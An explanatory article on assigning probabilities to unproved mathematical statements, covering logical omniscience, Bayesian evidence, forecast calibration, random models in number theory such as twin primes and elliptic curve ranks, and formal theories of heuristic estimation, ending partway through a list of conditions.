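# Heuristic probabilities for unproved conjectures in AI mathematics

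## What a probability for an unproved statement means

A heuristic probability is a number between 0 and 1 that a person or program assigns to a mathematical statement before anyone has proved or refuted it. Mathematicians mostly express such estimates in words, such as "probably" or "almost certainly", and use them to choose which problems to work on. Programs that search for proofs calculate them as numbers, often thousands of times in one search, to choose the next step. The estimates usually rest on heuristic arguments, which support an estimate or conjecture without proving it.

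### Truth, provability and resolution

"Probability" can mean three different quantities here, and people often confuse them. An invented example, the sevens conjecture, says that every power of 2 from 2¹⁰⁰ onward contains the digit 7. Suppose a computer has confirmed it up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which has 3,011 digits, and nobody has any idea how to prove it. If digits behave like rolls of a fair ten-sided die, the chance that none of the 3,011 is a 7 is 0.9³⁰¹¹, or about 10⁻¹³⁸. The chances for all the larger powers add up to less than 10⁻¹³⁰. The conjecture could be false only if the digits have some unsuspected pattern.

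The *truth probability* is the degree of belief that the statement is true, regardless of who might prove it. A cautious mathematician might put it at 0.99, leaving 0.01 for the possibility that an unsuspected pattern makes the statement false. The *provability estimate* is a prover's estimate of the probability that it can prove the statement within its budget. For a program with a year of computing time and no promising approach, that might be 0.02. The *resolution probability* is the chance that a given solver will settle the statement, by proof or by counterexample. If the same program has an even chance of finding a counterexample when one exists, its resolution probability is 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.025.

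| Quantity | Sevens conjecture | Its negation |
|---|---|---|
| Truth probability | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Provability estimate (one program, one year) | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Resolution probability (same program and year) | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The two truth probabilities add up to 1. The two provability estimates add up to only 0.025, and the remaining 0.975 is the chance that the question is still open at the end of the year. The 0.02 is a provability estimate, so it doesn't measure doubt about whether the conjecture is true.

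More computing time would narrow the gap for many statements but could not close it for all. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, and explicit enough for a computer to list, leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. Such a statement should get a truth probability of 1 and a provability estimate, within that system, of 0.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is a real example of the difference between the probability that a statement is true and the probability that it will soon be proved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* quotes Hardy and Littlewood as writing in 1922 that there was "no reasonable doubt" of its truth. In 2000 the number theorist Alan Baker thought further progress unlikely without a big breakthrough, and saw no sign of one. That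 year the publisher Faber and Faber offered $1,000,000 for a proof within two years, confident that its money was fairly safe. Someone who firmly believed the conjecture could still have made that offer, because it was only a bet against a proof by 2002.

Mathematicians need to estimate both the probability that a statement is true and the probability that someone can prove it. *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice* (Franklin, 2020) describes a supervisor who must choose a problem that a doctoral student will probably solve, at least in part, in three years. Knowing that a conjecture is true is not enough to make that choice. A similar choice comes up on a smaller scale within a proof. Someone trying to show that P implies Q often looks for an intermediate statement R, such that P implies R and R implies Q. R is useful only if it is true and someone can prove it. *What Makes Mathematicians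 Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (Gowers, 2023) points out that when there are several candidates, one has to decide which to try first and when to give up on it.

### The problem of logical omniscience

Ordinary probability theory gives an answer for the truth probability, but not a useful one. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, states the axioms of probability in a standard form: every logical truth has probability 1, no probability is negative, and the probability that one or other of two mutually exclusive statements holds is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that if A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A. If A is the axioms of arithmetic, taken as certain, then every theorem follows from A and so has probability 1. If a statement is refutable, its negation is a theorem with probability 1, so the statement has probability 0.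 If a proof of the sevens conjecture exists, the conjecture has probability 1 today, even though nobody has found the proof. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

The same problem arises for long computations as for famous conjectures. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The usual axioms of arithmetic also suffice to prove the output of any program that eventually halts, as *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) observes, so the reasoner would have to be sure of that output without running the program.

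People with limited time cannot obey these rules. Before the digit is calculated, one in ten is a sensible probability for it, and a person who had to bet would do badly to insist on 0 or 1. Such judgments can also guide larger decisions. In *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, the philosopher Corfield says that Andrew Wiles would hardly have given seven years to Fermat's Last Theorem without great faith that it was true. He also retells Henri Poincaré's story about the French Academy of Sciences. Before anyone had proved that squaring the circle was impossible, the academicians weighed the chance that an unknown author was right against the chance that there was one more madman in the world, and they refused to read any more papers on the problem.

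The Dutch book argument is a classic defence of the probability axioms. It says that if a person's betting odds break the axioms, a bookmaker can sell that person a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. This standard is too demanding for mathematics. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), following the philosopher Ellery Eells, note that the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the other party lacks. If the digit is in fact a 7, a reasoner who sells a ticket for 10 cents that pays a dollar on a 7 will lose 90 cents to anyone who has done the calculation. Corfield replies that this shows only that the reasoner is ignorant, since a better-informed opponent would also win bets on physics or on the date of the next election.

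In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a milder rule, under which logical facts constrain only the reasoners who know them. A person may then assign probability 0.6 to the claim that 91 is prime. Once they learn that 7 × 13 = 91 would make the claim false, they may assign that equation a probability of at most 0.4. Multiplying 7 by 13 settles both questions. Hacking's rule allows probabilities between 0 and 1 but does not determine them. Logical induction, the 2016 theory of Garrabrant's group, is meant to provide a way to assign probabilities before the logical connections are known.

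### The case for graded belief

Each possible value of an unknown digit of π gets probability 1/10 because there are ten digits and no reason to favour one. A conjecture has no such symmetry, so its probability has to come from evidence. In a 1954 book on plausible reasoning, the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya described how evidence can support a conjecture. In one of his patterns, a conjecture A implies a consequence B that would be very improbable by itself, and A becomes much more credible when B turns out to be true. A gains only a little if B was likely anyway.

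Gowers derives both patterns from Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Because A implies B, the theorem reduces to

P(A given B) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B given not-A) × P(not-A)].

If A implies B and P(A) starts at 0.5, learning that B is true raises the probability of A. If B had only a 1% chance of holding without A, the new probability is 0.5 / 0.505, or about 0.99. If B had a 90% chance of holding without A, it is 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53.

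The formula explains why mathematicians give less weight to long lists of checked cases than to precise predictions. Computers have confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to about 4 × 10¹⁸, but any particular large even number would very probably be a sum of two primes whether or not the conjecture held for all. *Non-deductive justification in mathematics* (Paseau, 2023) lists six sorts of evidence for the conjecture, and the checked cases are only the first. Mathematicians have proved weaker related results, including that every odd number from 7 upward is the sum of three primes. They have also proved that exceptions, if there are any, make up a share of the even numbers that tends to zero. The number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes also tends to grow, with always at least 500 near 100,000, so a sudden drop to zero at some enormous number would be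 very strange.

Numerical evidence can still mislead, and how strongly even a trillion confirmed cases support a conjecture depends on what else one knows about it. In every computed table, the number of primes below x was smaller than a standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, and for years mathematicians expected this to hold for all x. J. E. Littlewood proved that it fails for some x, but the first failure appears to be far beyond the reach of computers. For Goldbach's conjecture, as Paseau argues, checking small numbers is instead biased toward finding counterexamples, because small numbers have the fewest representations as sums of two primes.

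Mathematicians hold beliefs of quite different strengths on evidence of this kind. Gowers describes them as extremely confident of Goldbach's conjecture and almost certain that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems whose answers are easy to check are hard to solve). He says they think it probable that no fast method exists for factoring large numbers, but would not be greatly surprised if there were one. In 2023 he found them "quietly confident" of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are distributed, and, speaking as a non-expert, he gave it at least a 90% chance himself. On November 20, 2026, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reported a claimed proof of the hypothesis.

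People who accept that belief comes in degrees disagree about whether to express those degrees as numbers. Pólya thought that evidence determines the direction in which a belief should move, but that the size of the move may differ from one expert to another. The physicist Edwin Jaynes, who learned from Pólya, wanted rules so definite that a machine could follow them. Franklin holds that a given body of evidence supports a conclusion to a fixed degree, as a matter of logic, but he doesn't expect anyone to be able to calculate that degree in typical cases. Exact figures come naturally only where the evidence is itself a proportion, such as the share of patients that a drug has cured. Programming a machine to assign a conjecture a probability such as 0.73 follows Jaynes's approach, even if the designers don't share his view.

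### The missing frequency

A probability for Goldbach's conjecture can't be read as a frequency, the way a coin's 0.5 can, because the conjecture is either true or false and there are no repeated trials to count. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse doubted that probabilities could describe belief in the conjecture, because theorems, unlike scientific laws, are matters of proof. Corfield answers that proofs are never perfectly secure and, more importantly, that mathematicians change their degrees of belief for many reasons besides proof.

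Bayesians answer the frequency objection by saying that a probability can measure what someone knows about a fixed fact. A coin that has been tossed and hidden under a hand is already heads or tails, but someone who hasn't seen it is still right to give heads a probability of one half. Gowers applies this to arithmetic. About 7% of the whole numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime. He took five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰, starting at the 201st, added them to 1,000,000 and got 1,006,441. The procedure is not random, but before he tested the number and found it was prime, he had good reason to give it a 7% chance of being prime. The 7% is a base rate, the share of similar statements that turn out to be true.

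He suggests a less direct reading for a great conjecture. If Goldbach's conjecture were false, something close to a miracle would have to happen among the primes, and in mathematics a miracle has a reason behind it. Calling the conjecture almost certain then means that reasons of the required kind very rarely exist.

A probability for an unproved statement can be read as a frequency within a class of similar cases, but someone has to choose the class. The number e raised to the power π√163 begins 262537412640768743.999999999999. Someone who saw it as an arbitrary expression would have put the chance of its lying so close to a whole number at about one in a trillion. A number theorist, who knows that 163 has special properties, would have put it in a different class and given a different probability. Both could be reasoning well from what they knew.

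Franklin defines probability without a reference class, as the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion. Evidence can support a conclusion even when a proof also exists. Before the Greeks proved that equilateral triangles have equal angles, people could infer it from triangles they had measured, and that reasoning was still good after the proof. This explains how a necessary truth can have a probability of 0.9 given some body of evidence, but not whether 0.9 was the right figure. Checking that requires comparing many forecasts with their outcomes.

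### Scoring the forecasts

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the statements that a forecaster gives a 30% probability should come true. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen statement that came true had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

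In the table below, which uses invented numbers, a program estimates its chance of proving each of five statements and then proves two of them. The last two columns are for a second forecaster that gives every statement the base rate, 0.40.

| Statement | Program's forecast | Outcome | Squared gap | Rival's forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
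| B | 0.90 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.85 | 0 | 0.7225 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.80 | 0 | 0.6400 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| E | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5625 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| **Average** | **0.85** | **0.40** | **0.3875** | **0.40** | **0.24** |

Two successes and three failures make six pairs of a success and a failure. The success had the higher forecast in all six, so the program's AUROC is 1. Its calibration is very poor, because its forecasts averaged 85% and it proved 40% of the statements. The rival has a better Brier score, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its forecasts are useless for deciding what to try first. Subtracting 0.45 from each of the program's forecasts would lower its Brier score to 0.185 without changing the ranking. A search that only has to pick its next step can use badly calibrated forecasts, but a person deciding whether a problem deserves a month's work needs well-calibrated ones.

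Five outcomes are too few to measure calibration reliably, and a single outcome can't measure it at all. If a forecaster gives a statement a 90% probability and it turns out to be true, the squared error is 0.01, but a reckless forecaster who said 100% would have scored a perfect 0. Calibration is even harder to measure for truth probabilities because only forecasts for settled statements can be scored, and the conjectures that people manage to settle may not be typical of the rest.

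### Proof assistants

For programs, a *proof assistant* usually fills in the outcome column. This is software for writing statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check. Lean is a widely used proof assistant, and Mathlib is its shared library of definitions and proved theorems, which a proof can cite. A *goal* is a statement that remains to be proved, and a *tactic* is a command that reduces a goal to simpler goals or closes it. The induction tactic, for example, replaces a goal about all natural numbers with two goals, the case of zero and the step from n to n + 1. When no goals remain, the *kernel*, a small program at the core of the assistant, checks the finished proof and accepts or rejects it. If the kernel is correct, a proof it accepts is valid no matter how it was found. The kernel cannot check *statement faithfulness*, which is whether the formal statement matches the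 intended meaning of the informal conjecture. If someone typed 2¹⁰ for 2¹⁰⁰ in the sevens conjecture, the program could refute the mistyped statement at once, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and the kernel would accept the refutation.

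## Random models in number theory: twin primes and the ranks of elliptic curves

Number theorists often estimate probabilities by treating a fixed sequence, such as the primes, as if it were random. They give each number a probability of having some property, multiply the probabilities as if they were independent, and then correct for any connections they know about. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) use the title phrase for the multiplication step, which treats two events as unrelated until someone finds a reason to link them. From a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since nobody has measured how often such arguments support false conclusions.

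### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture states that there are infinitely many such pairs. A random model estimates how many there are below any limit N.

By the prime number theorem, a random whole number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N = 1,000,000, that is about 1/13.8, or 7.2%. The probability that x + 2 is prime is about the same. If x being prime and x + 2 being prime were independent events, both would happen with probability about 1/ln² N, and there would be about N/ln² N twin prime pairs up to N. For N = 1,000,000, this gives 5,239 pairs. The true number is 8,169, so the estimate is too low by more than a third.

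Most of the known connection between x and x + 2 comes from small primes. If x is odd, then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the chance that both are prime. A random x has a 2/3 chance of not being a multiple of 3, so if x and x + 2 were independent, the probability that neither is a multiple of 3 would be 4/9. The actual probability is 1/3, because x must leave a remainder of 2 on division by 3. The table makes this comparison for the first few primes.

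| Prime p | Neither number divisible by p, if independent | True share | Ratio | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1.500 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | 15/16 | 1.406 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | 35/36 | 1.367 |
| 11 | 100/121 | 9/11 | 99/100 | 1.354 |

For every odd prime the ratio is 1 − 1/(p − 1)². The running product converges to 1.3203, twice the *twin prime constant* C₂ = 0.660. The corrected estimate, 1.3203 × N/ln² N, gives 6,917 pairs below one million.

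The rest of the gap comes from using the density at N for the whole range. Numbers near 1,000 are prime about twice as often as numbers near 1,000,000. Adding up 1.3203/ln² t over every t from 2 to N gives 8,248 pairs, which is within 1% of the true 8,169. If twin primes occurred at random, the count would typically differ from 8,248 by about 91, so a difference of 79 is unremarkable. In 1923, G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published the general formula, which covers any pattern of primes that small divisors do not rule out.

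The expected number of pairs grows without limit as N grows. If the pairs were also independent events, infinitely many of them would occur with probability 1, so the conjecture would have a truth probability of 1 even though nobody has proved it.

Christiano and colleagues show that such a probability of 1 can be wrong. The same first steps, applied to x and x + 1, also give about N/ln² N prime pairs up to N and infinitely many with probability 1. But one of two consecutive numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair, and the first ratio in the table would be 0 instead of 2. The calculated probability accounts for chance variation, such as how many twin pairs fall between 10,000 and 10,100 (the corrected formula gives about 1.6, and there are four). It doesn't account for the chance that someone will discover a connection that changes the estimate. For twin primes, all known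 corrections together raise the first estimate by about 30%, and decades of counting have shown no sign of another.

### The gap between belief and proof

The twin prime conjecture was still open in October 2026. Mathematicians have made progress on a weaker problem, bounding the smallest gap between consecutive primes that occurs infinitely often. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that this gap is at most 70,000,000. James Maynard reduced the bound to 600, and in 2014 a collaborative project called Polymath8 reduced it to 246, where it stayed for twelve years.

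On August 31, 2026, Julia Stadlmann lowered the bound to 240 in *Bounded gaps between primes* (2026), which presents the small improvement as a proof of concept for a new method. theHigherGeometer (2026), who comments on mathematics on the social network Mathstodon, described her result as free of AI. Within days the company Axiom Math announced a bound of 212, which Charton, Hong and colleagues proved in *A new bound for small gaps between primes* by building on Stadlmann's work. Anthropic announced 188, and Su Weijie, a statistician at OpenAI, announced 186 after working with an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. In an interview with China Science Daily by 韩 (2026), *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, Su described the last step, from 188 to 186, as the most laborious. Lewulis (2026) reports in *Clusters of primes revisited* that several later preprints claim lower bounds.

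None of these gaps is close to 2. The proofs use sieves, which discard numbers with small factors and estimate how many primes are left. Sieves alone have great difficulty telling numbers with an odd number of prime factors from those with an even number, an obstacle called the parity barrier. Even assuming the generalized Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, a strong unproved conjecture about how the primes are spread, the method gives a gap of 6, and Su told 韩 that finer numerical work could not be expected to close the remaining distance. As with Goldbach's conjecture, people can be almost sure the statement is true and still see no way to prove it. A proof has to rule out connections that nobody has noticed, which a heuristic estimate can leave out.

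### Fermat's equation

We can test the same method on Fermat's Last Theorem, which has been proved. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more.

There are about X^(1/n) perfect nth powers up to X, so a number near X is one with probability of about X^(1/n − 1), ignoring a constant factor. Let a and b range between N and 2N. This gives about N² pairs, and each sum aⁿ + bⁿ is roughly of size Nⁿ, so it is an nth power with probability about N^(1 − n). The expected number of solutions in the range is therefore N² × N^(1 − n) = N^(3 − n). To cover all sizes, let N run through 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and add up the results:

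- For exponent 2 each range contributes about N solutions, so the total grows in proportion to N. There are indeed plenty, starting with 3² + 4² = 5².
- For exponent 3 each range contributes about the same amount, so the total grows like the logarithm of N, slowly but without limit.
- For exponent 4 each range contributes half as much as the one before it, and the total stays finite. For higher exponents it shrinks faster still.

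After a check of exponent 4 for all a and b up to 1,000, the expected number of further solutions without a common factor is about 0.0001, with the constants included. This is a strong heuristic case for the theorem at exponent 4, and it requires none of the methods in Andrew Wiles's proof.

For exponent 3, the estimate wrongly predicts infinitely many solutions, with a little more than one new solution for every thousandfold extension of the search. Leonhard Euler's work in the eighteenth century showed that there are none. The independence assumption fails because solutions of a cubic equation are linked. A line through two known solutions, or a tangent at one, usually leads to another. For a³ + b³ = c³, such a construction can be reversed, so any solution would yield a smaller one, and repeating this would produce ever smaller solutions. Positive whole numbers cannot keep shrinking forever,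 so no solution exists.

The links can also produce solutions. The random estimate for a³ + b³ = 9c³ differs only by a constant factor from the estimate for the previous equation, and nothing in it shows that this equation has solutions while the previous one has none. One solution is 1³ + 2³ = 9 × 1³. If negative numbers are allowed, infinitely many others follow from it, including 20³ − 17³ = 9 × 7³ and 919³ − 271³ = 9 × 438³.

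Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers, but a borderline estimate suggests that it does. There are about N³ triples (a, b, c) whose largest member lies between N and 2N, and for each triple, a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ has a chance of about 1/N³ of being a fourth power. Each doubling of N again adds about the same expected number of solutions, so solutions should exist unless some special structure prevents them. In 1988 Noam Elkies found one, 2682440⁴ + 15365639⁴ + 18796760⁴ = 20615673⁴, and proved that there are infinitely many.

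### The abc conjecture

In 2012 the mathematician Terence Tao gave a heuristic of this kind for the abc conjecture, a much more general statement about sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor. The *radical* of a number is the product of its different prime factors, so the radical of 72 = 2³ × 3² is 6. The conjecture states that for any fixed ε above 0, only finitely many of these sums have c greater than the radical of abc, raised to the power 1 + ε. In 1 + 8 = 9, for example, the radical of 1 × 8 × 9 is 6, which is less than 9. A more extreme case is 2 + 3¹⁰ × 109 = 23⁵, where c is 6,436,343 and the radical is only 15,042.

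Tao's argument starts from the estimate that, for α between 0 and 1, only about N^α of the numbers up to N have a radical of at most N^α. Suppose a, b and c have radicals of about N^α, N^β and N^γ. There are about N^(α+β) choices of a and b. If their sum behaves like a random number of size about N, its radical is as small as N^γ with probability about N^(γ−1). The expected number of examples is therefore N^(α+β+γ−1). If α + β + γ is less than 1, this number shrinks as N grows, and its total over all sizes is finite. If α + β + γ is exactly 1, the estimate is inconclusive, but the ε in the conjecture excludes this borderline case.

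The same calculation applies to Fermat's equation. If aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, the radical of the product of the three terms is at most abc, which is less than c³ = (cⁿ)^(3/n). The exponent 3/n is less than 1 for n ≥ 4 and equals 1 for n = 3, the case where the estimate above failed because of hidden structure.

Walter Stothers, and later R. C. Mason, proved the version of abc for polynomials. An identity between polynomials therefore cannot generate endless exceptions to abc the way the tangent construction generates endless solutions of cubic equations. This rules out one source of hidden structure for abc.

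### Cramér's model and Maier's theorem

In 1936 the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér proposed a random model in which each whole number n from 3 upward is "prime" with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. He used it to study the gaps between primes, and it suggests that the largest gap below x is about ln² x.

The model has an obvious defect, because it allows even numbers above 2 to be prime. Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that this defect doesn't average out over stretches of numbers that are not too short, though it had long seemed reasonable to hope it would. Near 10¹⁰⁰, for example, the stretch from x to x + (ln x)³ contains about 12 million numbers, and the model predicts about 53,000 primes among them. In the model, the ratio of the actual to the expected number of primes in such a stretch tends to 1 with probability 1 as x grows. For the real primes, Maier showed that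 there are stretches arbitrarily far out where the ratio exceeds 1 by at least a fixed amount, and others where it falls below 1 by at least a fixed amount. His result holds for any power of ln x above 1.

His proof uses the small divisors that Cramér left out. It takes the product P of all primes up to some bound. Just after any multiple of P, the numbers with no factor among those primes follow the same pattern as just after 0. Some stretches of the pattern contain more of these numbers than average, and others contain fewer. Primes can fall only on these numbers, so Maier picked stretches with unusually many or unusually few of them.

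Andrew Granville revised Cramér's model to account for small divisors and got a different prediction for the largest gaps, which should sometimes reach at least about 1.12 times ln² x. Neither computation nor proof can yet settle which version is right. The gap of 1,132 after the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371 is among the widest known relative to the size of the prime, at 0.92 times ln² x. In August 2026, a manuscript that lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its author raised the proved lower bound for the largest gaps, and Boris Alexeev then checked it in Lean, but the bound is still far below ln² x.

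Heuristics can also contradict conjectures that look natural and fit every computed case. Hardy and Littlewood made a second conjecture, that for any x of at least 2, the y numbers after x contain no more primes than the numbers from 1 to y. This seems plausible because primes become rarer as numbers grow. In the 1970s Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved that it is incompatible with the 1923 formula. There are 446 primes up to 3,159, but later searches found a pattern of 447 positions within 3,159 consecutive numbers that no small divisor rules out. The 1923 formula predicts that all 447 positions are prime at once infinitely often. Most number theorists favor the formula and expect the second conjecture to fail first at numbers far too large to search for.

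### Agrawal's conjecture

Searches and heuristics also disagree about a test for primes. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published the first fast test that is always right. Agrawal's conjecture would make it much faster, with a running time that grows roughly as the third power of the number of digits instead of the sixth. The conjecture concerns two numbers n and r with no common factor. The polynomials (X − 1)ⁿ and Xⁿ − 1 are each expanded, multiples of n are dropped from the coefficients, and X^r is replaced by 1 wherever it occurs. If the results are the same, then according to the conjecture either n is prime or r divides n² − 1.

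Researchers confirmed it for all r below 100 and n up to 10¹⁰. Primaboinca, a project that ran on volunteers' computers from 2010 to 2020, continued to 10¹⁷ and found no counterexample. Yet Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance had already given a heuristic argument that there are infinitely many counterexamples. They showed that, for r = 5, a product n of several primes is a counterexample if the primes satisfy a short list of conditions, including that p − 1 divides n − 1 and p + 1 divides n + 1 for each prime factor p. Very few products satisfy these conditions, but a large collection of suitable primes has so many products that some should do so by chance. They estimated that counterexamples eventually become fairly common, with a density near n that exceeds 1/n^ε for any positive ε.

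The two findings are compatible because of the word "eventually". The argument is not useful for numbers as small as 10¹⁷, where there are few suitable primes to combine, so finding no counterexamples in that range is weak evidence for the conjecture.

### The rank of an elliptic curve

An elliptic curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B, where A and B are whole numbers and one degenerate case is excluded. Number theorists want to know its *rational points*, the solutions in which x and y are each a whole number or a fraction. The cubic equations in the discussion of Fermat can be rewritten in this form.

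One rational point usually leads to others. On the curve y² = x³ − 2, the tangent at the point (3, 5) meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), and repeating such steps with lines and reflections gives infinitely many points. The *rank* is the number of independent starting points needed to reach all the rational points, leaving aside a finite set. A curve of rank 0 has only finitely many rational points. The curve y² = x³ − 2 has rank 1 because (3, 5) is enough. Bischoff explains in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that on a curve of rank 2, starting in one family of points never leads to the other, so two starting points are needed. Fermat's cubic has rank 0, and a³ + b³ = 9c³ has rank 1.

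Most elliptic curves have rank 0 or 1. No one knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and for decades many number theorists thought they had none. In a paper first posted in 2016, Jennifer Park, Bjorn Poonen, John Voight and Melanie Matchett Wood gave a heuristic argument that a limit exists.

The model replaces each elliptic curve with a random matrix, a square table of integers. The matrix is *alternating*, meaning that its diagonal is zero and the entry in row i, column j is minus the entry in row j, column i. The number of linearly independent vectors that the matrix sends to zero stands in for the curve's rank. The model uses alternating matrices because each elliptic curve also has a Tate–Shafarevich group, and the conjectured statistics of these groups match those of groups built from such matrices.

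The count by rank then takes four steps, all of them ignoring factors that grow or shrink more slowly than any power of H:

1. Define the height H of a curve as the larger of 4|A|³ and 27B². Up to height H, A has about H^(1/3) possible values and B about H^(1/2), so there are about H^(5/6), or H^(20/24), curves.
2. An n × n alternating matrix has n(n − 1)/2 free entries. If each can be as large as X, there are about X^(n(n−1)/2) matrices. Among those, about X^(n(n−r)/2) turn at least r independent vectors into zero, provided n and r are both odd or both even. Their share is (Xⁿ)^(−(r−1)/2).
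3. The size of the matrices has to suit the height of the curve. Known conjectures imply that the Tate–Shafarevich group of a rank 0 curve has on average about H^(1/12) elements, and the matrices reproduce this if Xⁿ is about H^(1/12). The share in step 2 becomes H^(−(r−1)/24).
4. Multiplying the number of curves by this share gives H^((21−r)/24) curves of rank r or more.

Each additional unit of rank costs a factor of H^(1/24). At height 10⁴⁸ that factor is 100, which makes the prediction easy to tabulate.

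| Rank at least | Exponent of H | Rough number of curves up to height 10⁴⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20/24 | 10⁴⁰ |
| 2 | 19/24 | 10³⁸ |
| 10 | 11/24 | 10²² |
| 20 | 1/24 | 100 |
| 21 | 0 | undecided |

For ranks above 21, the exponent is negative, so the expected number of new curves falls quickly enough with height that the total over all heights is finite. The heuristic therefore implies that only finitely many elliptic curves have rank greater than 21.

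Mathematicians have proved that ranks have no limit when the coefficients are polynomials over a finite number system instead of whole numbers. This is a serious objection to using a random model to predict a limit for whole numbers, because the proof relies on specially constructed curves that such a model would miss. No comparable construction is known for whole numbers, but mathematicians haven't ruled one out.

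### The records of 2026

The highest known ranks are well above 21. Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006. The record did not reach 29 until August 2024, but it then rose by three in two months.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the cryptographer Ava Howell used an internal version of the company's model Claude with what Bischoff describes as a relatively simple prompt. On August 20, 2026, a user called "ranksunbounded" submitted *curve #273*, which has rank at least 30, to the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard. Three days later, Howell submitted *curve #302*, which has rank at least 31. By October 17, Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had a curve of rank at least 32. That was still the record in November, when Quanta Magazine reported that AI-assisted searches in this period relied on a technique Elkies had pioneered in 2006.

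Such a record is easy to check. Andrej Dujella's record page *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) gives the equation, whose two large coefficients have 71 and 106 digits, and lists 32 points. A computer can confirm that every point lies on the curve, then calculate a determinant that would be zero if the points were dependent. The record is stated as "at least 32" because there could be further independent points that nobody has found. theHigherGeometer (2026) noted in October that the rank is exactly 32 if the generalized Riemann hypothesis and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture both hold.

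Finding one curve of high rank, or even a hundred, can't refute the statement that only finitely many curves have rank above 21. The rank 28 curve was already known when the heuristic was proposed, and it didn't contradict the statement any more than the new curves do.

The records are evidence against reading the matrix model as a description of every curve. The rank 32 curve has a height of about 10²²¹. If the formula is continued past 21, the expected number of curves with rank at least 32 up to that height is about 10⁻¹⁰¹. The factors that the heuristic ignores could change this figure a good deal, but it is hard to believe that they would make such a curve likely. A better explanation is that the searchers looked in special families instead of drawing curves at random. Elkies's technique starts from a family built so that every member already has many independent points, then looks for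 members with more. Curves from such a family belong to a different reference class, much as e^(π√163) does for someone who knows what is special about 163. The prediction holds only if these families also contain only finitely many curves above rank 21.

An infinite family of curves of rank 22 or more would refute the prediction. One way to get one is to find a single equation whose coefficients are polynomials in a variable t, with 22 independent points whose coordinates are also formulas in t. Substituting whole numbers for t would then give infinitely many curves, all but finitely many of rank at least 22. In 2006, Elkies constructed a family of this kind with rank 18, as well as infinitely many curves of rank at least 19, which is within the predicted limit.

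Counting ordinary curves is a less demanding test. In 2016 Jennifer Balakrishnan and colleagues published a database of all 238,764,310 curves up to height 2.7 × 10¹⁰. By the formula, the share of curves with rank 2 or more should fall in proportion to H^(−1/24). From height 1 to 2.7 × 10¹⁰, the share would fall by a factor of only 2.7, which is small enough for the ignored factors to hide.

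## Two formal theories: heuristic estimators and logical induction

Number theorists use judgment to choose a random model and decide which corrections it needs. Two groups of researchers have tried to replace some of this judgment with exact rules. One group proposed a type of program called a heuristic estimator, which would weigh heuristic arguments roughly as a proof checker tests proofs. The other group developed logical induction, in which a simulated betting market sets a probability for every statement and adjusts it as new theorems are proved.

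### Estimates that depend on arguments

A heuristic estimator, as Christiano and colleagues define it, takes a quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ and returns a number, Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ), which is the best estimate of X in light of those arguments. With no arguments it returns a default estimate, whereas a proof checker returns no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid proof. If X is defined as 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, the estimate is the statement's probability. The estimator takes a set of arguments because a heuristic argument, unlike a valid proof, can be overturned by a new argument.

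Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to meet six conditions:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
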